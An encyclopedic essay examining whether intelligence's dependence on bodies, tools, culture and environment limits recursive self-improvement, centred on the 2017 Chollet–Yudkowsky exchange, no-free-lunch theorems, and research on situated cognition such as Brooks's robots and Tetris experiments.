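# Situated and culturally embedded intelligence as a limit on self-improving AI

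## The intelligence explosion and the claim that intelligence depends on its setting

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that follows once machines can design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Some critics object that intelligence depends on a body, surroundings, tools, language, other people and what earlier generations worked out, rather than residing in a single brain or program. They conclude that a single system cannot improve itself far beyond what its circumstances allow. Someone can accept this account of intelligence but reject the conclusion about how far machines can improve.

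### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument from there is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person can.
3. If people built that machine, it could design one better than itself, since it can outdo anything people can design.
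4. The new machine could do the same in its turn, and so could its successors.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected such machines to design all later ones.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) to show what it assumes. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

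Recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion only if the gains do not shrink too quickly. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. Intelligence then grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still builds a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. On balance he still finds the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design, as between Turing, who helped create the computer, and an average person. J. S. Hall argues that if humans can build a machine equal to themselves, that machine can presumably build another equal, but it does not follow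 that either can improve itself without limit.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how much the speed of a self-reinforcing process can vary. A reactor's growth depends on *k*, roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The Chicago reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, but only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out at once, output would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*. Yudkowsky does not argue from this that minds behave like uranium, but the example shows that a process that feeds on itself may or may not leave people time to react.

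### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

Good looked to the human brain for the design of the first ultraintelligent machine, offered a theory of how the brain works, and thought the machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed starting instead with a seed AI, a term he dates to 1998 in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a seed AI as one designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. In recursive self-improvement, each improvement to an AI system makes the next one easier to find. A program that gets better at programming can rewrite the parts of itself that do the programming, then use its new skill to rewrite them again.

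The 2002 paper describes a gradual start. In the early stages, human programmers do nearly all the improving, and the AI at most improves small components to meet targets the programmers set. Self-improvement starts to matter only once the system is fairly intelligent.

In the paper, Yudkowsky classes human culture as weak self-improvement, in which a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. Human knowledge grew faster and faster because each discovery made others easier, but people's brains stayed essentially the same. In strong self-improvement, changes to the stock also make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI's self-improvement would be strong because it could use its discoveries to improve its own equivalent of a brain.

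This distinction assumes that the improver is the brain. Someone who thinks that writing, algebra and laboratories are part of what makes discoveries will say that the human improver has changed enormously in five thousand years, so strong self-improvement is not new.

### The embedding claim

Most people would get lost if they tried to multiply 347 by 86 in their heads. With a pencil and paper, most adults who went to school can do it in a minute or two. They write down 6 × 347 = 2,082, write 80 × 347 = 27,760 underneath, and add the two results to get 29,842.

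The brain is the same in both attempts, but on paper the 2,082 stays written down while the person works on the next line, and the columns show which digits are tens and which are thousands. The person never has to do anything harder than multiply two one-digit numbers and carry. Other people worked out the digits, the columns and the procedure over many centuries, and a teacher passed them on.

The *setting* of a mind or model is everything outside it that its performance depends on, including its body, surroundings, tools, language, other people and institutions. The *embedding claim* is that intelligence depends on its setting and partly consists of it. The first half is mild, and the multiplication example establishes it for at least one skill. The second half is more contentious. It implies that the paper used for the multiplication is part of the system that does the thinking, whereas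 the common-sense view is that the paper aids a thinker who is complete without it.

Several lines of research stand behind the claim, and they don't all say the same thing.

*Situated cognition* is the view that circumstances shape thinking from moment to moment. A cook who lays out ingredients in the order they will be used has less to remember, because a glance at the worktop shows what comes next. On this view, a theory of the cook's thinking that leaves out the worktop will be wrong.

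In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the *extended mind* thesis, that external objects such as notebooks can be literal parts of a person's mind. They argued that if a notebook does for its owner what memory does for other people, its location outside the skull is no reason to exclude it from the owner's mind.

*Distributed cognition* is the study of thinking as a process spread across several people and their instruments. A researcher might study a whole crew and its charts and dials as one system, tracing how a reading on a dial becomes a spoken number and then a mark on a chart.

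*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent, such as written arithmetic. Researchers sometimes describe a population as a *collective brain*, a single system for producing ideas whose output depends on its size and how its members are connected. Some of what a population knows is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and being around others and do not write down.

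A reader can accept all the work on cumulative culture and still think the extended mind thesis is a confusion about the word "mind". Most of the arguments about AI that follow require only that intelligence depends on its setting, so they are unaffected if the extended mind thesis is wrong.

### The limit claim and its three forms

The *limit claim*, which is stronger than the embedding claim, is that because intelligence depends on its setting, one system cannot bootstrap itself far beyond that setting.

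A person can accept that intelligence depends on its setting and still expect an intelligence explosion, although people often run the two claims together. Chalmers defended the argument for an intelligence explosion twelve years after helping to launch the extended mind thesis, and he listed putting a brain in an ever more sophisticated environment as one possible route to greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky, in the reply that MIRI published, also accepts that problem-solving needs an environment, and denies that any major technical writer on the subject ever said otherwise. Pointing out that humans need paper, teachers and each other is therefore not yet an objection to their view. Long multiplication fits either view, because a person without paper is stuck, but people who had paper went on to build calculating machines, which changed the setting for everyone after them.

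The claim that an AI's setting limits its self-improvement comes in three forms, and critics tend to switch between them. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, used all three in a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion.

One version of the claim is that there is a *ceiling*, so no system gets far above its setting. Chollet wrote that context puts "a hard limit" on how useful software can become. On this view, a born mathematician in a society with no writing and few number words would not have arrived at calculus, and our society would limit a machine of great native ability in the same way. The ceiling can rise as the setting improves, but the system can't get far past it. A single clear case of a system going far beyond what its setting supplied would be strong evidence against the ceiling, at least for that kind of task.

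Another form of the claim is about *pace*, and holds that a system improves only as fast as its setting changes. Chollet called the rate "roughly linear". Someone who holds this view can accept that machines will eventually far surpass humans, but denies that this will happen quickly, because even a faster thinker has to wait for experiments, factories and the training of people. This form therefore depends on which inputs AI research can't do without, how slow they are, and whether AI can speed them up. It would allow AI to improve quickly if the setting started to change quickly.

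The last is a *location*. Improvement happens across a whole society rather than within a single system. Chollet writes that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI. Yudkowsky sketches a similar scenario and tentatively attributes the rough view behind it to the economist Robin Hanson. In it, any one AI is insignificant beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so progress in AI comes mostly from the world economy, with AI doing a growing share of the work.

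A society-wide process need not be gentle. Hanson's forecast, as Yudkowsky reports it, has the world economy doubling every month to every year. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026) similarly rejects the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence, but still expects an explosion, one that is "plural, social" and bound up with humans. If so, Good may still have been right about how fast improvement goes, even though he was wrong about who does it. Locating intelligence in society rather than in a single mind offers little comfort on its own to someone worried about losing control of AI.

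### Language models and agents

Good's work and Yudkowsky's early work described machines that did not exist. Most of the systems that now provide evidence about these claims are language models, and how developers build them affects how much of the human setting they start with.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the fragment that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. After trillions of such steps, the weights encode a great deal of what people have written down, including facts, languages,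 programming habits and styles of argument, so the model starts with knowledge that a lone human in the wild would not have.

Developers then train the model further, using good answers written by people and people's ratings of the model's own answers. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they also use a *verifier*, which is any check that scores an AI's output without a human judge, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. In *self-play*, a system similarly learns by playing against copies of itself, and the rules of the game determine the winner. This kind of training can in principle make a system better than its human teachers, because the score no longer depends on what any human would have done.

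A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so anything it works out during a task is lost unless something outside the model stores it.

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal. The model produces a command, such as one to run code or search the web, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. The cycle then repeats. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) presents agent systems as a way around the weaknesses of text prediction alone, because they add planning, memory and coordination between several models. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) calls much of this "a sophisticated facade" that imitates real agency. This section can leave that dispute mostly open, because the limit claim concerns what such systems can achieve,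 whatever they are called. But an agent clearly has a setting, which includes its files and tools, the surrounding program, other agents, and the people who chose the goal.

Modest self-improving programs already exist, and they depend on that setting. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed them and found that nearly all get better at tasks within a fixed framework, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. When a model revises its work using only its own judgement, the gains level off after a few rounds, and sometimes the work gets worse. The more ambitious systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, still rely on benchmarks and scoring criteria that people devised. The embedding claim describes these programs well, but whether the limit claim does too depends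 on whether people must keep supplying the checks.

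## The 2017 exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky quoted the essay a passage at a time in his reply, which MIRI published the same year. He aimed only to test whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. So even if Yudkowsky is right on every point, an explosion could still be impossible for some reason Chollet didn't give.

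### The brain in a jar

Chollet accuses believers in an intelligence explosion of imagining a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. Yudkowsky rejects the charge. He argues that humans can still think on the Moon, far from the setting that shaped their minds, because the Moon is like the Earth in the ways that matter most. An electron's charge there will be the same tomorrow as it was yesterday, so people can keep learning from experience. He says human brains would stop working in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but nobody is trying to build AI for such a universe.

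The charge misstates what Yudkowsky believes. It might still be a fair complaint about emphasis, since a person can agree that minds need environments and then ignore the environment when estimating how fast a mind could improve. But supporting that complaint requires an estimate of how much the environment slows improvement, and the image of the jar doesn't provide one.

### The no free lunch theorem

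Chollet also claims that the "no free lunch" theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his summary of the theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems.

The mathematician David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) sums them up as showing that if all problems are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and guesses before each bowl whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two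 mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the 8 histories, every rule is wrong half the time.

Two of those rules, the copying rule and the contrary rule, predict T on the first morning. After that, the copying rule predicts that each day will be like the one before, and the contrary rule predicts that it won't.

| History | Mistakes by the copying rule | Mistakes by the contrary rule |
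| --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total out of 24 guesses | 12 | 12 |

If the cook makes oatmeal in three-day batches, only TTT and NNN happen. The copying rule then makes one mistake in six guesses, and the contrary rule makes five. The theorem is still true, but it averages over eight histories, six of which no longer occur.

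The main problem with Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem is that the theorem gives every possible history equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next case is then always fifty-fifty however many cases came before. They think a weaker result survives, that no learner is universal, because any fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. That is also true of human brains, which still do science. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a short article that Yudkowsky links to, makes this point against anyone who uses such theorems to rule out machine intelligence. It also grants that some theorems of this general kind do constrain the real world, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids perpetual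 motion machines.

### Laplace's rule and degrees of generality

Yudkowsky's own example uses coins. Suppose a coin may be biased, and that before the first flip every possible frequency of heads, from 0 to 1, seems equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the probability that the next flip is heads, after M heads and N tails:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 4 heads and no tails, the probability is 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about 0.665, close to the observed frequency of two-thirds. The rule initially favors neither heads nor tails, and its estimate can shift toward either as the flips accumulate.

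Laplace's rule can't do well on every sequence of coin flips. It does better on lopsided sequences only because it does worse on mixed ones. Four flips have 16 possible sequences, and someone who considers them all equally likely gives each a probability of 1/16. Laplace's rule gives HHHH a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5, and TTTT the same. The other 14 sequences share the remaining 3/5, and each gets less than 1/16. HHTT, for instance, gets 1/30.

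That is a good trade if some coins are biased. If all the coins are fair, the rule soon settles near 50% and loses little. Someone who insists that all sequences are equally likely never learns from the flips, and still expects tails half the time after a thousand heads in a row.

Yudkowsky uses this to rank predictors from less to more general:

- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one kind of coin and can't adapt to any other.
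- Laplace's rule nearly matches it on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and copes with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time as well.
- A human can also spot patterns in the order of the flips. After HTTHTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/14, while most people would be nearly certain of heads.
- Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer could run, considers every sequence a program could generate and favours those with short programs. It would eventually learn any pattern with a compact description.

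Each of these is more general than the one before it in the sense an argument about AI requires, because it does well in more of the worlds that resemble ours. It does not have to win in every possible world, and none of them does.

Wolpert has a rejoinder that is better than Chollet's original argument. He uses an even spread of problems as a tool for proving theorems, and never claimed that real problems are evenly spread. He argues that knowing the world is uneven isn't enough to show which algorithm suits it. Scientists often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means holding back some data and picking the algorithm that predicts it best. Across all possible problems, picking the algorithm that predicts it worst wins just as often. Wolpert says nobody has managed to state the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation the right choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald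 reply that he hasn't justified treating all problems as equally likely either. The dispute is a version of David Hume's problem of how to justify learning from experience. That problem applies to human science as much as to AI, so it is no particular reason to expect AI to stop near the human level.

There is also direct evidence that different real problems share structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry. They then trained neural networks designed for image recognition on these images. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to the networks' built-in preference for simple patterns, which tends to help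 with real data.

Chollet later conceded the main point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he writes that "every possible problem" in the theorem means an even spread over all problems, which doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He still holds that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when they have to find the longest. But he sees no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and allows that people may build systems that generalise better than humans do.

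The argument came back in December 2025, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, replied that under real limits of time and memory people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. It gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who it says is good at chess only by human standards.

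Goldfeder and colleagues may be right about humans, but their argument does not support a ceiling on AI. They use the theorem to recommend specialised systems that outperform people at anything important. If even the best human player is poor at chess, human performance is a low standard.

### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet next asks what would happen to a newly formed human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. He doubts that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. Human brains have built-in expectations of hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head, and he thinks they need these expectations to gain control of a body at all.

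Yudkowsky answers with the coin rules again. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always gives 73%, unable to learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73% (73/100) but changes with new flips. He says that this second kind could learn a 7% coin after another thousand flips. That is a little optimistic, because the estimate would have fallen only to about 13% by then, and it would take about 6,500 flips to get below 8%. So a strong wrong expectation can take a lot of evidence to unlearn, which is a point in Chollet's favour, but that doesn't make unlearning it impossible.

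Nobody has run the octopus experiment, so Chollet and Yudkowsky are both guessing about the result. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that the result may not matter. People who had to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console would use their whole intelligence, as they do to fly aeroplanes, and wouldn't have to rely on infant reflexes. They could also train a machine learning system to work the arms, perhaps with Chollet's own library, Keras. Yudkowsky thinks this last case is the closest to what a seed AI would do. The thought experiment gives a good reason to believe that human brains start out fitted to human bodies. To show that this limits AI, Chollet would have to establish that every possible mind is as tightly fitted to one body, and that designers couldn't change that.

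### Children raised without human company

Chollet then turns to feral children, who grow up in the wild from their earliest years. He writes that they become "effectively animals" and can't acquire language or human behaviour when they return to other people, though he admits that the evidence is scarce.

Yudkowsky compares children who grow up without other people to animals that grow up in the dark. The visual part of the brain needs light to develop properly, but light doesn't supply all of its structure. Because the animals' ancestors could all see, evolution could produce a visual system that needs light to finish developing. He thinks that if one child in ten had always grown up in darkness, evolution would probably have solved the problem, perhaps by having the eye send the brain made-up shapes to practise on. Similarly, children have always grown up among other people, so their failure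 to develop alone doesn't show how much information other people supply, or that a brain couldn't have held that information from the start.

That answer works better for basic habits of thought than for what a culture knows. According to Chollet's 2019 paper, genes acquire information very slowly through evolution, and only about things that stay the same over long periods. This helps his side, because algebra and English don't meet that condition. A child has to learn them from other people, and no amount of selection would have changed that. But this is a limit on genes, and an engineer can copy a library into a machine in an afternoon. Yudkowsky similarly points out that evolution never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs, but people have designed and built skyscrapers and cars.

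A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* thought that Chollet's two examples contradict each other, because the octopus is meant to show that much is built into the human brain and feral children are meant to show that much isn't. This objection seems too strong, since a brain could have fixed expectations about its body and still depend on other people for language. Chollet's later paper describes human minds in roughly this way, as neither blank slates nor collections of ready-made programs. Still, the examples support two different kinds of dependence, on a body and on other people, and an AI might escape one but not the other. A language model, for example, has no body, but its training text is full of human culture.

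### From "some experience" to "too much experience"

Chollet concludes from these examples that tuning an agent's brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily more intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone does not increase a factory's output. In his view, a mind, its body and its environment have to develop together.

The analogy depends on which part of the factory is slow. A faster belt helps a lot if workers at the end of the line are waiting for boxes, but achieves nothing if they are already packing as fast as they can. The analogy therefore assumes what Chollet has to show, that brains aren't the slow part. Another commenter on LessWrong mocked the reasoning by applying it to computers, where it would mean that faster processors are useless without a faster keyboard and mouse.

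Yudkowsky also objects more generally. He agrees it is mathematically true that a learner needs *some* experience to get from general assumptions to skill at a particular problem, but says it doesn't follow that the learner needs a lot, or so much that progress has to be slow. He asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus body. He calls the mistake "bounded, therefore harmless", after the argument that a flame-retardant suit will protect people from a supernova because a supernova isn't infinitely hot. The name comes from *Harmless supernova*, a list of bad arguments for thinking that something is safe.

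In the coin example, Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to get close to the right answer for a 73% coin, and no method can get the same confidence from two. Those flips would take about two centuries at one a year, or a fifth of a second at a thousand a second. A claim about pace therefore depends on both how much experience the task takes and how fast that experience can be gathered. Chollet's essay doesn't establish either for AI research.

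Yudkowsky doesn't establish them either. He only supposes the three days, and his evidence that learning can go that quickly comes from the board game Go, which a computer can play against itself as fast as its chips allow. Drug trials and building chip factories don't speed up in the same way. His objection refutes the claim that progress must be slow because learning takes experience, but it leaves open whether progress will be slow.

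### No single brain has designed a better one

Chollet argues that if one person could design an intelligence in a lifetime, one of the billions of people who have lived would have done it by now. A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that the same reasoning would prove that no unsolved problem will ever be solved.

The objection is a little unfair, because Chollet does expect people to build superhuman AI. He claims that it will take a whole civilization. But the billions of lives he cites are still weak evidence, because nearly all of those people lived before computers existed and hardly any of them were trying to build such an AI.

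Chollet then says that future superhuman AIs won't be able to develop AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can". This treats an AI as if it were in the position of one human being. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should expect that, since evolution didn't fit people for designing minds, while an AI might be larger and faster, specialise in programming, and connect directly to its own computing tools. He thinks Chollet needs the premise that no single agent can get much further with a problem alone than civilization has got after a lot of effort. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a counterexample to this as a general rule, and so is AlphaGo Zero's record at Go.

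Chollet could instead rely on a narrower premise, that designing AI is a special case. Yudkowsky asks what makes it special. One possible answer is that a chess game produces a clear winner within hours, while no comparable test shows whether one design for a mind is better than another. So the broad premise is false, but the narrow one may still be true, and Chollet would need to argue for it. A defender of Chollet could also point out that a team built Deep Blue, drawing on centuries of chess knowledge. This is a fair point about where such machines come from, but it doesn't establish a limit on what they can do once they exist.

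### Civilization as the thing that improves itself

Chollet's last major argument is that recursive self-improvement is not new, and that better brains would be one more example of it. In his view, most of civilization's problem-solving ability is in shared tools rather than in brains, and civilization has been improving that ability for thousands of years. Similarly, better manufacturing robots make better robots, and rich investors have more to invest. He says none of this has led to explosive growth because bottlenecks and opposing forces keep progress roughly linear.

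Yudkowsky accepts that the world is full of positive feedback loops, but argues that experience with slow ones does not prepare people for a fast one like a fission bomb. The human loop, he says, works through people who talk slowly and have to train each new generation from scratch. He also answers, here and throughout, that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and humans still far surpassed them.

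Chollet also writes that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky points to world GDP as a counterexample. Yudkowsky is right about the literal claim, but exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, which gives people plenty of time to react.

Science is a better comparison, since research is what an AI would have to speed up. Chollet says that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history. He blames human bureaucracy and doesn't expect the same problem within a single unified agent. He may be right, but he doesn't argue for this in the reply. If the cause is that discoveries get harder to make, a unified agent would face the same difficulty.

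Chollet writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with ordinary computers and no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up only fifty times, which is still enormous. The guess depends on how much of the work is thinking. If everything else took as long as before, a fiftyfold gain would require thinking to take up about 98% of the time now. If it takes up half, the gain is only twofold. Yudkowsky does expect the researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner, though. Chollet's claim seems to imply that the speed-up would make no difference, which is very hard to believe, but the size of the difference depends on facts about research that neither of them gives.

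### Aaronson and Barak

In *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found Chollet's essay annoying. He called the no free lunch theorem a trivial statement about random problems and said that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He answered Chollet's claim that people of extreme intelligence don't achieve extraordinary things by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He found some valuable critiques in the essay, but thought Chollet came nowhere near the standard computer scientists have for proving that something is impossible.

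Aaronson didn't conclude that an intelligence explosion is likely. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side. His worry about AI had grown over the previous decade as known methods, with more data and faster computers, worked much better than he had expected. He said he did not know how much further those methods would go.

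Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, read the essay because of Aaronson's complaint. He expected to dislike it but found that he agreed with parts of it. Like Chollet, he thinks that when individuals have changed the course of history, intelligence alone usually wasn't the reason. He also thinks it doesn't help to treat computer systems as a new species with minds like ours. He disagrees with the title and with the claim that scientific progress is linear. Barak writes that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science. For example, physicists run computer simulations, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He thinks a large and fast enough simulated population of average people would also speed up discovery, but he expects the acceleration to come mostly from better tools.

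Barak's view shows that one can accept some of Chollet's claims and reject others. He agrees that progress comes from a whole society and its tools, but for that reason he expects it to keep getting faster. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring. He sides with those he calls the alarmists on whether people should worry about deploying technology that they can't predict and that could do great harm.

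## How bodies, surroundings and tools do part of the thinking

Barak expects discovery to speed up mainly through better tools. How much these tools would help an AI depends on how tools and surroundings take over parts of a task. Researchers have studied this in robots, conversations and a video game.

### Robots that look instead of remembering

In the 1980s, most AI researchers expected an intelligent robot to turn its camera images into a symbolic description of the scene, reason about the description, and then act. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) argued that much of the description was unnecessary because "the world is its own best model". A description of a room goes out of date when someone moves a chair, but a robot can look at the room again. If it senses the right things often enough, it can manage with a much smaller description, or sometimes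 with none.

Brooks and his colleagues at MIT built robots in layers, and each layer connected sensors to motors. In a robot called Allen, the first layer steered away from obstacles and the second picked a random direction about every ten seconds. The second layer did not have to handle obstacles, because the first was still steering the robot away from them.

Another robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its parts coordinated through the robot's position and movement, without sending each other messages. A laser system turned the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started reaching once the wheels stopped. When the can came between the fingers, it broke an infrared beam, which made the hand close, and the arm then pulled back. This also made Herbert flexible. If a person put a can in its hand, the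 fingers closed and the arm pulled back as usual.

The method works only for things a robot can sense at the time, so it is little help in planning a route to another building. Toto, a later robot from the same group, kept a map of landmarks, although the map was spread across many small programs. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical look at this work, quotes Brooks as later saying that robots may have partial models of the world.

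Brooks went further and inferred from evolution that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and expert knowledge are fairly simple once a creature can do both. His evidence was that vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Language models have since acquired language and a lot of expert knowledge without having bodies or learning to move, perhaps partly because people with bodies wrote the text they were trained on.

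*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, had already argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying intelligent agents in real environments. It proposed using operating systems and databases instead, where experiments are cheaper and easier. A program can look up the current contents of a database just as the robot Herbert's arm checked the wheels.

### Plans that leave out the details

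Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a report for Xerox, compares people's plans to maps. A map can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will be able to see it. Similarly, a recipe that says to fry onions until they are soft doesn't give a time, because the cook can check the pan. Many AI researchers instead treated a plan as something like a program, a list of steps that produces the action when someone carries it out.

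Suchman accepts that people make plans and that plans are useful. She regards them as resources that people use while acting, along with whatever they find in the situation. A plan can't specify how to fit it to the circumstances, so the person has to work that out each time.

One of her examples shows how much of this work people do without noticing. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students put yes-or-no questions to someone they believed was a counsellor in another room. The answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. When two answers conflicted, some decided that the counsellor had learned more and reconsidered. Suchman thinks this helps explain why people found DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, intelligent. Some of the intelligence in a conversation with a machine may come from the person reading its replies.

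Her argument applies better to some plans than others. A recipe leaves a lot to the cook, but a computer runs a program exactly as written. AI agents combine the two, because the program around the model runs the same loop every time, while the model can rewrite its plan whenever a command produces an unexpected result.

### Turning the pieces in Tetris

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, measured this kind of help in the video game Tetris. Shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of players' keystrokes and tested how fast players could rotate the shapes in their heads. They also wrote a program that plays like a conventional planner. It identifies the shape, decides where to put it, and makes only the moves needed to get it there.

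If people played like that, a shape with four different orientations would need zero, one, two or three turns equally often, or 1.5 on average. Players turned the shapes more than that. They also began turning them before they could have chosen where to put them, occasionally within a tenth of a second, when part of the shape was still hidden above the screen.

This may be because pressing a key shows players how a shape would look after a turn faster than they could imagine it. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the key. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head, or about three to four times as long. Their estimate comes from a pilot test with only three players, but the gap is large enough that a moderate error wouldn't change which method is faster.

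Kirsh and Maglio call an action *epistemic* if its main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable, and *pragmatic* if its purpose is to bring the physical goal closer. The clearest epistemic action in their Tetris data is a check against the wall. Before about 1% of drops, the player moved the shape to the side wall and back, apparently to count the columns. This takes the shape away from its target, so it makes no sense as a pragmatic move. Players did it mostly before long drops, when the column is easiest to misjudge. Shapes fell about 19 or 20 squares on average after a wall check, compared with 13 to 16 normally.

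In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh reported that Tetris players undo a larger share of their moves as they improve. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite among strong players. They recorded 173 games by 59 people, from near-beginners to experts, at two tournaments they ran. The best players rarely moved a shape to the wall to check its position or turned it more than they needed to. In one game of 1,281 shapes, a player scored over a million points and only once kept turning a shape after it had been through all its orientations.

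Both results may be right. On the looser measures, these actions became more common among weaker players before declining, and Destefano and colleagues estimate that Kirsh and Maglio's players were fairly weak. The measures also miss some epistemic actions. If a rotation helps the player decide but also leaves the shape the right way round, it doesn't count as surplus.

Destefano and colleagues suggest that people use whichever method takes less effort, and that practice makes the mental method faster. If so, a player may need the key at one level of skill but hardly use it at the next. A system may likewise not always need the supports it needs now.

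### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the Tetris figures in *The extended mind* to argue that such actions can literally be part of thinking. They compare three people judging whether a shape fits a gap. One rotates it mentally, another presses a button to rotate it on a screen, and the third has a future brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. The implant seems to be part of its owner's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Ruling it out for that reason would assume from the start that thinking happens only inside the skull.

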